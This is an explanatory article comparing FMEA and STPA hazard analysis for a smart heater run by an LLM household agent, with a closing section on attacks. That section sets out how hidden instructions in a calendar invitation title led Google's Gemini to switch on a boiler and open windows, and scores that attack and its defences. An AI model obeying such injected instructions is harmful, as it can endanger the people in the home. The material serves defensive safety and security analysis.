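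The newer table changes little for the heater, rating both the cut-out and the agent Low. In the matrix that Barsalou prints, any row with an occurrence of 1 is also Low, even at a severity of 10, so a team that believes a deadly failure is nearly impossible does not have to look at it again. Older practice was stricter. According to Quality Digest, a severity of 9 or 10 used to require attention whatever the RPN, so the team would have had to look at the cut-out.

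### The fire that has no row

Suppose one heater leaves the factory with a cut-out that soon welds shut. Nobody knows, because the cut-out sends no signal. One morning a quilt slides off a shelf and covers the whole heater. At 8:30 the agent starts the heater for the owner's call, but the owner has decided to take the call elsewhere and the room is empty. The quilt catches fire. A working cut-out would have opened, and a person in the room would probably have pulled the quilt away.

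The worksheet has a row for each of the two failures. Neither reaches 100, and no row describes them together. In the agent's row, the team rated severity at 3 assuming that the cut-out works, since an FMEA normally considers one failure at a time with everything else in order. The cut-out's row lists a fire, but its ratings would be the same for a heater that only a person standing beside it could switch on. If an agent often heats empty rooms, the cut-out is more likely to have to act with nobody there to help, and neither row accounts for this.

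A cautious team could instead rate the agent's row for the worst outcome, which gives 9 × 5 × 6 = 270 and a High priority. But the missed "off" command and the stuck relay can end in the same fire, so they would also need a 9, and severity would no longer help to rank them. For a product that runs unattended, trusting the cut-out too much is still a more dangerous mistake than giving too many rows a 9.

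The towel fire, in which the cut-out worked but stayed too cool to open, is even harder to find with FMEA. The method allows customer misuse as a cause, so an experienced engineer might list a towel as a cause in the heating element's row, but would have little reason to think about the owner's calendar while going through the heater's parts.

### Adding combinations, and what they cost

Barsalou writes that FMEA is known to be weak on failures that require several events at once. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), working at the carmaker BYD, made the same criticism in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* and extended it to failures with a common cause.

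The obvious repair is to add a row for the two failures together, "cut-out welded shut and agent starts the heater in an empty room". Its occurrence should be 2, because the pair is nearly as common as the welded cut-out alone. One in 150,000 heaters has a welded cut-out, which stays welded. One in 400 of the agent's starts is in an empty room, an average of two or three per 1,000 starts, so most heaters with a welded cut-out will eventually run in one. Multiplying the two rates would give 1 in 60 million, an occurrence of 1 and an automatic Low priority, but that would wrongly treat the share of heaters with a welded cut-out as a chance that applies afresh at each start. With an occurrence of 2, a severity of 9 and a detection of 6, the row comes to 108 and a Medium priority, higher than either failure got separately.

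The difficulty is the number of such rows. A list of n failure modes contains

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs. Fifty modes, a modest number for a connected heater, give 1,225 pairs. At five minutes each, they would take about 100 hours. The same fifty modes give 19,600 groups of three, or more than 1,600 hours.

Teams can shorten the list by keeping only pairs in which a protective device fails along with something else. If the cut-out and the tip-over switch account for four of the fifty failure modes, 184 such pairs remain, which is a few days' work. The shorter list would include the quilt fire but not the towel fire, in which no protective device failed. To catch the towel fire, the team would have to add conditions that are not failures, such as a towel on the grille or an out-of-date calendar, and adding fifty of those would raise the total to 4,950 pairs.

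A fault tree avoids the listing by starting from the accident. The analyst writes "fabric on the heater catches fire" at the top and works down to the conditions required for the fire: the element is on, fabric covers the grille, nobody removes it, and the cut-out stays closed. All four must hold, so an AND gate joins them. The cut-out may stay closed because its contacts have welded or because the air around it is too cool, so an OR gate joins these two causes. The quilt and the towel appear in one diagram, and if the analyst has probabilities for the branches, they can also calculate the probability of the fire.

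However, the tree includes only what the analyst thinks of. The analyst must think first of the accident and then of the cool air around the cut-out. Zhong and colleagues judge fault trees weak at finding unknown risks and at handling the surroundings or timing conflicts, all of which matter in the towel fire.

### Writing failure modes for a model

Rows, pairs and trees all require a written description of how the agent can fail, and a parts list doesn't help to produce one. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Some doubted that anyone could divide a model into functions. A research scientist explained that a large model's functions are spread across its internals, so there are no boundaries along which to divide it.

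The heater's maker can avoid this problem by instead listing the agent's functions: switching the heater on or off, setting a temperature, scheduling both, and reporting the heater's state. Each failure mode then describes something an engineer could see in a tool call or a reply.

| Failure mode | Example on the heater | Causes that need different fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong device | The call names the bedroom heater | Vague request; old device list; owner moved the heater |
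| Wrong time | Heating starts at 20:30 instead of 8:30 | Misheard request; server in another time zone; cancelled meeting still in the calendar |
| Invented sensor reading | The agent reports 21 °C while the heater is offline | Model fills a gap with a plausible number; software passes on a blank; model repeats an old value |
| Ignored refusal | The owner says "leave it off" and the agent starts it | Refusal lost in a long conversation; an earlier schedule still active; an email with the opposite instruction |

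"Hallucination" would be a poor entry in the left-hand column because it describes an error inside the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* explains how such an error can turn into an incorrect tool call and then affect later steps, but the heater receives only the call. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar idea, "hazard contribution modes", which sort a learned component's outputs by how they can lead to a hazardous state.

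The right-hand column shows the drawback of this approach. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts 15 failure modes of language-model applications into reasoning failures, input and context failures, and system and operational failures. A call to the wrong heater could come from any of the three, and fixing one cause does not fix the others. Retraining the model, for example, will not correct an old device list. A team that lists "wrong device" once, with one cause and one occurrence rating, will probably fix only that cause and then lower the rating as if it had fixed them all.

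*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, argued by contrast that existing methods should apply to machine learning. It reasoned that faults in machine learning can only raise a component's error rate, so they all appear as one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. It added that ordinary software mostly fails in the same way. This is correct for the form of the worksheet, but "incorrect output for some input" would cover every row in the table above, and an engineer could not design a safeguard or a test from it.

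### Why the occurrence ratings are guesses

For a relay, a manufacturer can switch a few hundred samples until they fail, then look up the occurrence rating in a table. There is no comparable failure data for the agent unless someone tests it on the tasks it will do in homes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) acknowledges that there is still little data on how agent systems fail in real use. One person Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 said you don't know whether such risks are 10 percent or 90 percent likely.

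Published severity ratings are no better supported. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates a list of agent failures and labels the ratings as its authors' illustrative judgements, without empirical validation. If a heater maker copied the ratings into a worksheet, that caveat would be lost.

Even a measured error rate needs a unit, such as errors per command, per home or across all homes. If the agent wrongly starts a heater once in 400 commands and a household sends three commands a day, the mistake happens in that home about every four months. Across 100,000 such homes, it happens 750 times a day. The rate can also change overnight in all of these homes when the provider updates the model, whereas relays from the same production line wear out at different times.

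A reasonable team would therefore enter a range instead of a single number. For the agent's row, an occurrence rating from 3 to 7 gives an RPN from 54 to 126, which spans the threshold. The action priority is Low across the whole range because the severity is 3.

### Attempts to adapt the method to machine learning

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied ordinary FMEA to systems that generate images from text. They analysed how the training data was prepared, how the image model worked with two filters, and how artists used the finished product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. They found 22 failure modes in data preparation, 12 of which had clear social or ethical consequences. They found another 14 in the model with its filters.

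Many of the failure modes were already known, such as filters that let sexual content through. At least one seemed new. A filter meant to remove other languages could also remove recent English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, making the product less useful to artists from those groups. The team found this without detailed knowledge of the model, which is encouraging for a heater maker, who can't look inside the agent either. The team describes the work as a proof of concept, and none of its members had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

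*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) tied the ratings to frequencies. Its occurrence scale runs from below 0.01 percent to above 5 percent, and its detection scale runs from a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a failure to a more than 1 in 5 chance. These scales let analysts check a rating later, but the numbers still came from expert judgement because robust data was lacking. The paper also reduced the causes of a faulty prediction to three: broken hardware, an unstable model or an improper input.

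The most developed adaptation analyses how the model is made rather than how it behaves. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) treats the making of a model as a production process with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and lists failures and remedies for each. For example, slow data collection can leave a model trained on the wrong season. The worksheet comes with failure modes already filled in, which should help teams that have never done an FMEA. It would help the agent's provider more than the heater's maker, who has no access to the training. The paper leaves it to future work to show that the method brings a benefit.

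A year later, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues returned to the method in *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026). They wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the usual ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning, and used an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot as examples. They also added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before it examines any step of the training.

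Other researchers have tried to automate the ratings. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews several such projects, including a neural network that predicts RPNs for food supply chains. These tools can make ratings faster and more consistent, but a network trained on past ratings will also repeat their omissions, including household agents, which no past worksheet covers.

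Few companies outside the traditional safety industries do this kind of analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) attribute the low uptake of hazard analysis for machine-learning products to the time and paperwork it takes and to developers' lack of safety training. A team that struggles to find 12 hours for one worksheet is unlikely to spend another 100 on the pairs.

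## System-Theoretic Process Analysis, worked on the same heater

The towel fire has no row in the FMEA worksheet because no part breaks. An analyst who uses STPA looks for its cause in the commands that switch the heater on and off. STPA is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed in the early 2000s. In her model, safety is a control problem, and an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, whether or not a part has failed.

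The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from a car ferry in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device and the ferry both worked as intended, but the cars moved with their engines off while on the ferry, so the device disabled them and nobody could drive them ashore.

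Older methods split a system into parts, analyse each part and combine the results. Leveson argues that this works only when each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system and there are no feedback loops between parts. A heater and its household agent don't meet that condition, because the heater changes the room temperature, and the agent reads that temperature and bases its next command partly on it.

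The handbook divides the work into four steps. The analyst names what must not happen, diagrams who or what controls the heater, finds the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous, and explains how the command could be given in those circumstances.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is anything the people with a stake in the product would find unacceptable. For the heater, L-1 is death or injury and L-2 is property damage. A maker could add the cost of a recall, since the method works for any kind of loss.

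Hazards, in the narrower sense that STPA gives the word, are harder to write. Leveson and Thomas offer some practical rules. A hazard should be a state the designers can influence, which excludes "a towel is on the grille". It should also be a state the product never needs to be in, which excludes "the heater is hot". They advise against naming single components or using the word "unsafe", and suggest regrouping a list that grows beyond seven to ten entries. Three hazards are enough for this example, though a full list would also include electric shock:

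- H-1: The heater is hot enough to ignite fabric while nobody is watching it. [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: The room is too cold for the person in it. [L-1]
- H-3: The room is too hot for the person in it. [L-1]

H-2 is easy to forget because "off" is nearly always the heater's safe state. A healthy adult in a cold room can put on a jumper or leave. An infant can't do either, and a frail person may not be able to or may not notice the cold in time, so a heater that stays off can be as dangerous for them as one that stays on.

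The analyst rewrites each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. H-1 becomes "the heater must not be hot enough to ignite fabric while nobody is watching it". A second kind of constraint applies once the hazard exists: if the heater does get that hot, something must detect it and end the heating before the fabric ignites. Neither constraint mentions a sensor or a switch, because choosing the means this early could lead the analyst to overlook a better one. Figures can also be added later. The handbook's examples use "TBD" wherever a specialist still has to supply one, and a heater engineer should probably ask a paediatrician what temperature is too cold for an infant.

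The two constraints conflict at three in the morning in a cold nursery. The infant is asleep and nobody is watching the heater, so the constraint from H-1 requires the heater to be off or cool, while the one from H-2 requires warmth. STPA has no rule for resolving this conflict, but it exposes it while the design is still easy to change. A heater whose surfaces stay below the ignition temperature of cotton, even under a blanket, would satisfy both constraints. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes this sort of redesign, which eliminates the hazard, as the gold standard in STAMP.

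### Step 2: the control structure

The second step produces a diagram called a control structure. Controllers with more authority are higher on the page, with commands running down and feedback running up. A line means only that commands or feedback can travel that way, not that they arrive or that anyone obeys the commands.

The owner is at the top of the heater's diagram, as the occupant who gives the orders. The owner makes requests to the agent, which sends tool calls to the cloud service, which here stands for both companies' servers. The cloud service passes commands to the microcontroller, which switches the element through the relay, and the element heats the room. The air sensor reports to the microcontroller, which sends the reading up through the cloud service and the agent to the owner. One line runs directly from the owner to the heater, because the owner can walk in and unplug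 it. The thermal cut-out is beside the microcontroller as a second controller of the element, with no line between the two controllers.

An infant in the room gives no commands and receives no reports, so the infant belongs at the bottom of the diagram, as part of the room.

Each controller has a process model, which is the set of things it treats as true about what it controls. Leveson and Thomas call these things beliefs, whether the controller is software or a pilot. A mechanical cut-out has no beliefs in the everyday sense, but its designer chose where to put it based on an assumption that can be wrong in the same way.

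| Controller | What its process model contains about the room | How that can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Memory of the last visit, plus what the agent reports | A child has since hung a blanket over the heater |
| Household agent | Air temperature, target, online status and relay signal; occupancy inferred from the calendar and email | The calendar is out of date, or the heater is now in another room |
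| Cloud service | The last reported state and the next scheduled command | The heater went offline after its last report |
| Microcontroller | Temperature at the air sensor and its own last signal to the relay | The sensor sits in a draught, or the relay has welded shut |
| Thermal cut-out | Temperature near the top of the casing, taken to represent the whole heater | The grille is far hotter lower down, under cloth |

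To check the diagram, the analyst takes each responsibility, identifies the information a controller would need to carry it out, and looks for the feedback that would supply it. For example, some controller must avoid running the heater while it is covered. That requires information about whether anything is touching the grille, and the only controller with any such information is the owner, who relies on memory. The analyst can see this gap before analysing any commands. A parts list would not reveal it, because the list includes only sensors that were fitted.

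### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen and describe the list as provably complete. The table applies all four to the agent's two main commands, with the context first in each entry and then the hazard.

| The agent's command | Not given | Given in the wrong context | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or kept on too long |
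|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start heating | An infant or frail person is in a cold room [H-2] | Fabric covers the heater and nobody is there [H-1]; the room is already hot and the person in it cannot leave [H-3] | Early: nobody has arrived to see the heater [H-1]. Late: the infant's room is already too cold [H-2] | Heating ends while a frail person still needs it [H-2]; heating continues after the last person leaves [H-1] |
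| Stop heating | The last person leaves the room [H-1]; the room gets too hot for a sleeping infant [H-3] | An infant is asleep in a cold room [H-2] | Early: the room is not yet warm enough for a frail person [H-2]. Late: the fabric has begun to char [H-1] | Not applicable |

A full entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. An example is "the agent gives the start command when fabric covers the heater and nobody is there [H-1]". The context must be the true state of the room. Writing "the agent starts the heater because it wrongly infers that someone is home" would be a mistake at this stage, because it includes a cause and may lead the team to overlook other causes of the same command.

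The last column applies only to commands that have a duration. A start command has an entry because it begins a period of heating, but a stop command is over as soon as the agent sends it. If a team treats both as instant, heating that goes on too long becomes a stop command that comes too late. Either cell is fine, as long as the table includes the case.

Commands that contain a number need extra attention because the number can be too high or too low. A target of 31 °C instead of 21 °C would be a nuisance in the study but could lead to H-3 in a nursery.

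An entry belongs in the analysis even when a safeguard exists. The FMEA team gave the agent's mistaken start a severity of 3 because they assumed the cut-out works. In STPA, the same command leads to H-1 and from there to death or injury, because the analyst assumes worst-case surroundings and does not count on the cut-out. The handbook explains that nobody would deliberately design a controller to give dangerous commands just because a backup exists.

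Safeguards can also create new entries. Ending remote heating after two hours is a good rule for an empty study, but in a nursery it would switch the heater off in the middle of a winter night, which leads to H-2. A team that looked only for fires would add the rule and miss this problem. With H-2 on the list, the team has to decide what the heater should do after two hours if nobody answers a warning, and it may conclude that this heater should not have remote control in a nursery.

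The team then turns each entry into a constraint on the controller, such as "The agent must not start heating when fabric covers the heater." This agent cannot comply because it cannot detect the fabric, and rewording the language model's instructions would not change that. The maker can instead fit a sensor, enforce the constraint in hardware, or allow remote starts only when a person in the room has just checked the heater.

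### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action comes about, or how a safe command goes wrong before it takes effect in the room. Leveson and Thomas warn that beginners tend to list single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "delayed message", and so end up with something like FMEA. A scenario has to describe how the causes combine.

In the first scenario, a child drapes a blanket over the cold heater on Sunday afternoon to build a den. The owner's calendar shows a Monday working from home, so on Sunday evening the agent schedules the study heater for 8:30. The owner decides at breakfast to go to the office instead and doesn't update the calendar. The cloud service sends the command on time. As in the towel fire, the cut-out stays too cool to open, and the blanket chars.

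The agent's process model had two flaws that need different repairs. Its information about the owner was out of date, which the agent's provider could address by requiring a fresh sign that someone is home, such as a spoken request from inside the house. It also had no information about the blanket, and an up-to-date calendar would not have supplied any. Even if the owner had stayed home, a blanket on a heater in an empty study could have burned while the owner made coffee. The heater's maker would have to address that, perhaps by adding a second cut-out lower down.

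The second scenario begins with a correct command. The owner tells the agent to turn everything off and leaves the house. The agent sends the stop command, the cloud service replies that it has accepted the command, and the agent tells the owner that everything is off. But the Wi-Fi dropped a minute earlier, so the heater continues to follow the last command it received. A window in the study is open, so the air never reaches 21 °C and the microcontroller keeps the element on continuously. The draught then blows a curtain against the grille.

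The agent treats a command as carried out when no feedback shows that it was, an error Leveson and Thomas call common. It should report "off" only after the heater has confirmed it. If no confirmation came, the owner would return to the house, or at least to the phone, but the curtain would still be on the grille. The Pod outage already raised the question of how long a heater should run without a connection, and that limit is hard to choose for a nursery.

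In the third scenario, a baby is harmed by cold even though the heater's protective cut-out works correctly. A parent asks the agent to keep the baby's room at 20 °C overnight. At midnight a quilt slips against the heater, the casing overheats, and the cut-out opens and stays open. Because the cut-out sends no signal, the agent still has the heater recorded as on. By four o'clock the room is at 13 °C. The agent has that reading, but an open window would explain it equally well, and the agent has no instruction to wake a parent for an open window.

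A fire investigator would count the cut-out as a success because the heater didn't burn the house down. But the quilt (materials layer), the silent cut-out (embedded controls) and the plausible guess about a window (model) together exposed the baby to H-2. A simple fix is a rule outside the model that sounds an alarm on the parent's phone if the heater shows as on for an hour and the room gets colder.

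For security, the handbook adds a check at each point of a scenario for whether an adversary could cause the same condition on purpose.

### When the controller is a language model

Most of this analysis would look the same for a heater on a programmable timer. Researchers who have applied STPA to learned systems mostly report that its steps still work but need adapting. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to three cases: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature infants, a learned controller that doses insulin, and a storyboard image generator. The paper found that all the steps applied. The adaptations depended on how opaque and autonomous each system was and how complex its outputs were, so an analyst cannot copy them from one type of AI to another. The insulin controller is the closest to the heater because it acts on the physical world without a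 person approving each command.

Existing work on STPA for AI offers limited help with a household agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes in step 4. But it places the AI in the process that a human controls, and leaves automated AI controllers, like the one in the heater's diagram, for later work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does make a language model the controller, but the system it analyses is a tool for writing safety analyses.

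In a thermostat, the process model is a variable in a program, and an engineer can look up its value. A language model has no variable that holds "the owner is at home". An engineer can log the text the model received, including the calendar entry, but asking the model produces only another output, which may not match whatever led to the command. One partial remedy is to make every tool call state its grounds in fixed fields, such as "room occupied: yes; source: calendar". The model could fill these in wrongly, but an ordinary program can at least reject a start command whose only stated source is a calendar.

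In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) instead extended the diagram into the model. They had surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learned systems, mostly vehicles, ships and industrial robots. The only household product was a smart television, in a study of privacy. Nearly all the papers analysed the system only in operation, although a model's errors may come from its data or training. Their variant, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing the training, carrying it out and evaluating the result. It also adds loops for the layers inside the network.

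The team applied DeepSTPA to an emergency brake that had learned by trial and error. They found an unsafe action by a developer, who could supply an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training. An analysis of the brake on the road would not have included that developer. The team rated their own method as more comprehensive than STPA but high in time, cost and difficulty. Like the ML FMEA, DeepSTPA would help the agent's provider more than the heater's maker.

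Step 4 covers faults in the control algorithm, the rules a controller uses to choose its commands. The rules may be wrong, or the program may not follow them, but an analyst can't check for either fault if nobody wrote the rules down. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the controller's behavior instead of reading its rules. They trained a simulated delivery drone, split its mission into phases (take-off, obstacle avoidance, landing), listed unsafe control actions for each phase, and then changed the conditions to see which of those actions occurred.

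Without wind, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 of its flights. Its success rate fell to 95 percent in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9, and 40 percent at 18. The flight paths showed that it usually tried to avoid the tree but steered too weakly or too strongly. Even in still air, it came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre limit, which the perfect success rate did not reflect. The team concluded that the drone was safe only in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second.

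Twenty flights is a small sample, since a drone that hits the tree one time in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of 20 clean runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can miss rare cases and that a simulator may leave out things that happen outdoors. The idea still applies well to the heater. Instead of wind, the tests would use stale calendars, vague requests and missing sensor readings, each made gradually worse until the agent starts giving the commands in the table. The vagueness of a request is harder to increase in steps than wind speed, so the limit of safe operation will be less sharp.

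The four types in step 3 may be complete for any one command, but the analyst needs a list of commands to apply them to. The heater accepts only a few commands, while the agent can issue many more, and the agent's list grows whenever the owner buys another device. If the owner says "make the study cosy", the agent might start the heater and close the motorised curtains, which might then hang against the heater's grille. Each command is safe on its own, and the heater's maker may not know that the curtains exist.

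Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, address such combinations. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and then reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues. They adapt STPA's early steps to derive requirements for the agent and turn these into rules that software outside the agent enforces on every tool call. The rules come in four kinds. For the heater they might look like this:

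| Kind of rule | Effect | Possible rule for the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the call | No start command within an hour of closing the study curtains |
| Mustlist | Requires another call | Every start command needs a scheduled stop |
| Allowlist | Lets the call through without asking | The owner has just asked for heat from inside the study |
| Confirmation | Asks the user first | The only reason for heating is a calendar entry |

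To apply the last rule, the software has to know where the agent's information came from, so Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool label its data, including how far to trust it. They tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent. A checking program quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data when the model had no rules, but found none among the sequences it searched once the rules were added. They planned, but had not yet built, software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

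Rules like these give guarantees about tool calls, but whether a fire starts depends on conditions in the room. An owner who confirms a start command from the office can't see the blanket any better than the agent can. The mustlist rule also needs an exception for the nursery, or it will stop the heating there too. The team chose a narrow calendar agent because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one. A household agent is very general-purpose, which is a good argument for giving the heater its own small set of permitted calls.

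Another way to handle open-ended requests is to analyse each one when it arrives. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, in which a language model receives the user's command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person (including age group and limits on mobility) and a list of what the robot can do. Before the robot gets a plan, the model looks for hazards related to the task, the surroundings and the user, in four categories each. A profile that mentions an infant could help the model identify H-2, which the heater's agent cannot reliably do now. The scene description would still have to include the blanket. The hazard analysis also comes from a language model, so it may overlook what the agent overlooked. Hong and colleagues recommend treating the model in any such product as an unreliable component, and that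 applies to a model that checks for hazards too.

### Where the method falls short

STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas leave them out deliberately, because past data is a poor guide to a new design full of software, and because people are bad at judging how likely unusual events are. They report that teams on real projects often dismiss hazards as marginal even when the hazards have plausible causes. In one of their examples, a manufacturer had estimated that an aircraft battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

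That is a strong argument against trusting a made-up number, but the heater's maker still has to decide what to fix first. The handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they lead to, but every entry in the table above leads to L-1, so they all rank equally. A blanket over a heater in an empty room and a toddler's room at 31 °C are surely not equally common, and some of the relevant rates, such as how often relays weld shut, are known well enough to use. The maker would do better to take the scenarios from STPA and look for their frequencies elsewhere than to treat them all as equal.

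The results also depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. A single box labelled "occupant" would combine the adult who gives the orders with the infant who gets cold, and most of the H-2 entries would disappear. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applied STPA to an AI company's own coding agents, accepts that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different structures and found different hazards. It treats this as normal for such methods, whose purpose is to make the judgements open to audit. That position is fair if someone outside the team does audit them.

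Tests of STPA suggest the same. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, measured how consistent analysts' results were when they repeated an analysis and how well those results matched a reference. Of the three methods compared, STPA identified the most risks, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, found that STPA performed best of four methods against a benchmark. Each method had only one analyst, though, so the result may partly reflect which analyst used STPA. A heater maker could reduce this dependence on the analyst by having two people draw the control structure separately and comparing the drawings before step 3.

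STPA's most serious weakness for a product that can start fires is its treatment of materials. Leveson and Thomas state that a control structure does not typically capture physical proximity between components or the spread of fire, which together determine whether the towel burns. The diagram has a line from the element to the room, but it doesn't show how far the cut-out is from the covered part of the grille, or how much hotter the grille gets under cloth. "Fabric covers the heater" is in the table only because the analyst already knew that people hang things on heaters. Dust on the element or a casing that turns brittle after five winters would be easier to find with FMEA. In STPA they enter in step 4, as disturbances or changes over time, if someone on the team thinks of them. A software team working alone probably won't, so the engineer who tests the heater under towels should be present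 when the team writes the scenarios.

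## Analysing hostile inputs and remote takeover

The blanket fire in the STPA scenarios needs the heater to be covered by chance on the same morning that the calendar is wrong. An attacker who wants the heater on in an empty study can make the calendar wrong by sending a false entry.

Companies usually assign accidents and attacks to different people. A safety engineer asks how often parts fail or commands go wrong, and treats a combination of three unlikely conditions as very unlikely. A security engineer asks what an outsider could reach and how hard that would be, and often thinks mainly of stolen data and accounts. Each can leave the heater fire to the other, because the safety engineer considers a malicious command a security breach, while the security engineer sees only that a heater came on.

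The simplest way to combine the safety and security analyses is to ask, for each unsafe control action, who could cause it deliberately and what they would need.

| Unsafe control action | Who could cause it on purpose | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts the heater when fabric covers it and nobody is there [H-1] | A stranger | The owner's email address, and an agent that acts on what it reads |
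| The agent stops heating while an infant sleeps in a cold room [H-2] | A former partner | A phone still logged in to the household account |
| Heating continues after the last person leaves [H-1] | Someone outside the house | A way to interrupt the Wi-Fi before the "off" command arrives |
| The cloud service starts many heaters at once [H-1] | A thief, or an employee of the heater's maker | One credential that the server accepts for every heater |

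Attacks and accidents involve the same hazards, so some repairs work against both. For example, a second cut-out near the bottom of the grille opens regardless of who started the heater. But the accident frequencies don't apply to attacks. An agent may mistakenly start the heater in an empty room once in 400 starts, while an attacker can choose an empty room every time.

### How an invitation switched on a boiler

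*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant switch on a boiler, turn on the lights and open the windows in an apartment. The attack used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them. The attacker only has to place content where the agent will read it, and needs no access to the conversation between user and agent (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026).

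The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the owner's settings, the invitation may appear in the calendar before the owner accepts it. Gemini consists of a central model and several specialised agents. When the owner later asks about upcoming events, the calendar agent reads the titles and passes them to the central model, which then has the attacker's instructions in the same text as the owner's request. In the boiler attack, those instructions took effect when the owner next sent an ordinary reply, and the central model called the agent that controls the home.

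Google had tried to prevent this kind of attack by allowing only the central model to call other agents and by keeping each agent's working text private. But the calendar agent had to report its results to the central model, and that report included the instructions.

The team ran the attacks on their own accounts. Google lets users limit the invitations that appear automatically, for example to those from known senders. That keeps out many strangers, but the team points out that a spouse, a boss or a former friend may already count as known. These people may also know which room the heater is in.

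### Scoring the attack

Nassi and colleagues rated their 14 scenarios using an adapted version of ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. The impact of an attack is the worst of four ratings (financial, operational, safety and privacy), each on a scale from negligible to critical. Its likelihood is the mean of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The table gives the scores for the boiler attack before and after the team's proposed defences.

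| Factor | What the original attack needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate's skills | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The owner's email address | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | A question people often ask | 2 | 2 |
| **Mean** | | **2.5** | **1.17** |

A mean of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The team rated the boiler's safety impact as moderate, its financial and operational impacts as minor and its privacy impact as negligible, so the overall impact is moderate. In their matrix, "very likely" and "moderate" give a high risk, which matches their published rating. That rating doesn't depend much on the exact likelihood scores, which would have to fall by five points in total before the risk dropped to medium.

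The team rated four scenarios critical: opening the windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, and a worm that spreads through email. Two more were very high, four were high (including the boiler and the lights), three were medium and one was low. Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71 percent, were therefore high or above, but the paper's headline figure is 73 percent. The team probably counted the video attack twice, since it delivered that attack both by invitation and by email, which would give 11 of 15.

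The proposed defences include keeping each agent's working text separate, limiting chains of tool calls, asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside material, and comparing the results of running the request with and without that material. The team judged that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, doctoral-level skill in AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood to "unlikely" and the boiler's risk rating to low. Of the 14 scenarios, six end up at medium risk, four at low and four at very low.

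This improvement may not hold. The "unlikely" band ends at a mean of 1.2, so one extra point on any factor would raise the mean to 1.33, moving the boiler to medium and the windows back to high. An expert could easily add that point by publishing a working attack, which would spare other attackers the preparation. The team also estimated the "after" scores without running new attacks.

The team reported its findings to Google in February 2025. In a statement printed in the paper, Google said it had since extended user confirmations to risky operations, including device control, and added filters for suspicious links and hidden instructions. It said it had also rerun the original attacks and many variations to check the defences. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the team had filmed the attacks.

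Asking the owner to confirm should work better against a hostile invitation than against the towel fire, because even an owner at the office knows whether they asked for heat. The protection weakens if the agent asks so often that the owner approves requests without reading them.

### The same command sent to a covered heater

The moderate rating for the boiler's safety impact comes from the team's scale, not from an examination of the boiler. The scale defines "moderate" partly by example, and one example is an attacker switching on a boiler. "Severe" covers actions with possible consequences beyond the direct result, such as a burglar climbing through an opened window. "Critical" means the physical outcome could threaten the user's life.

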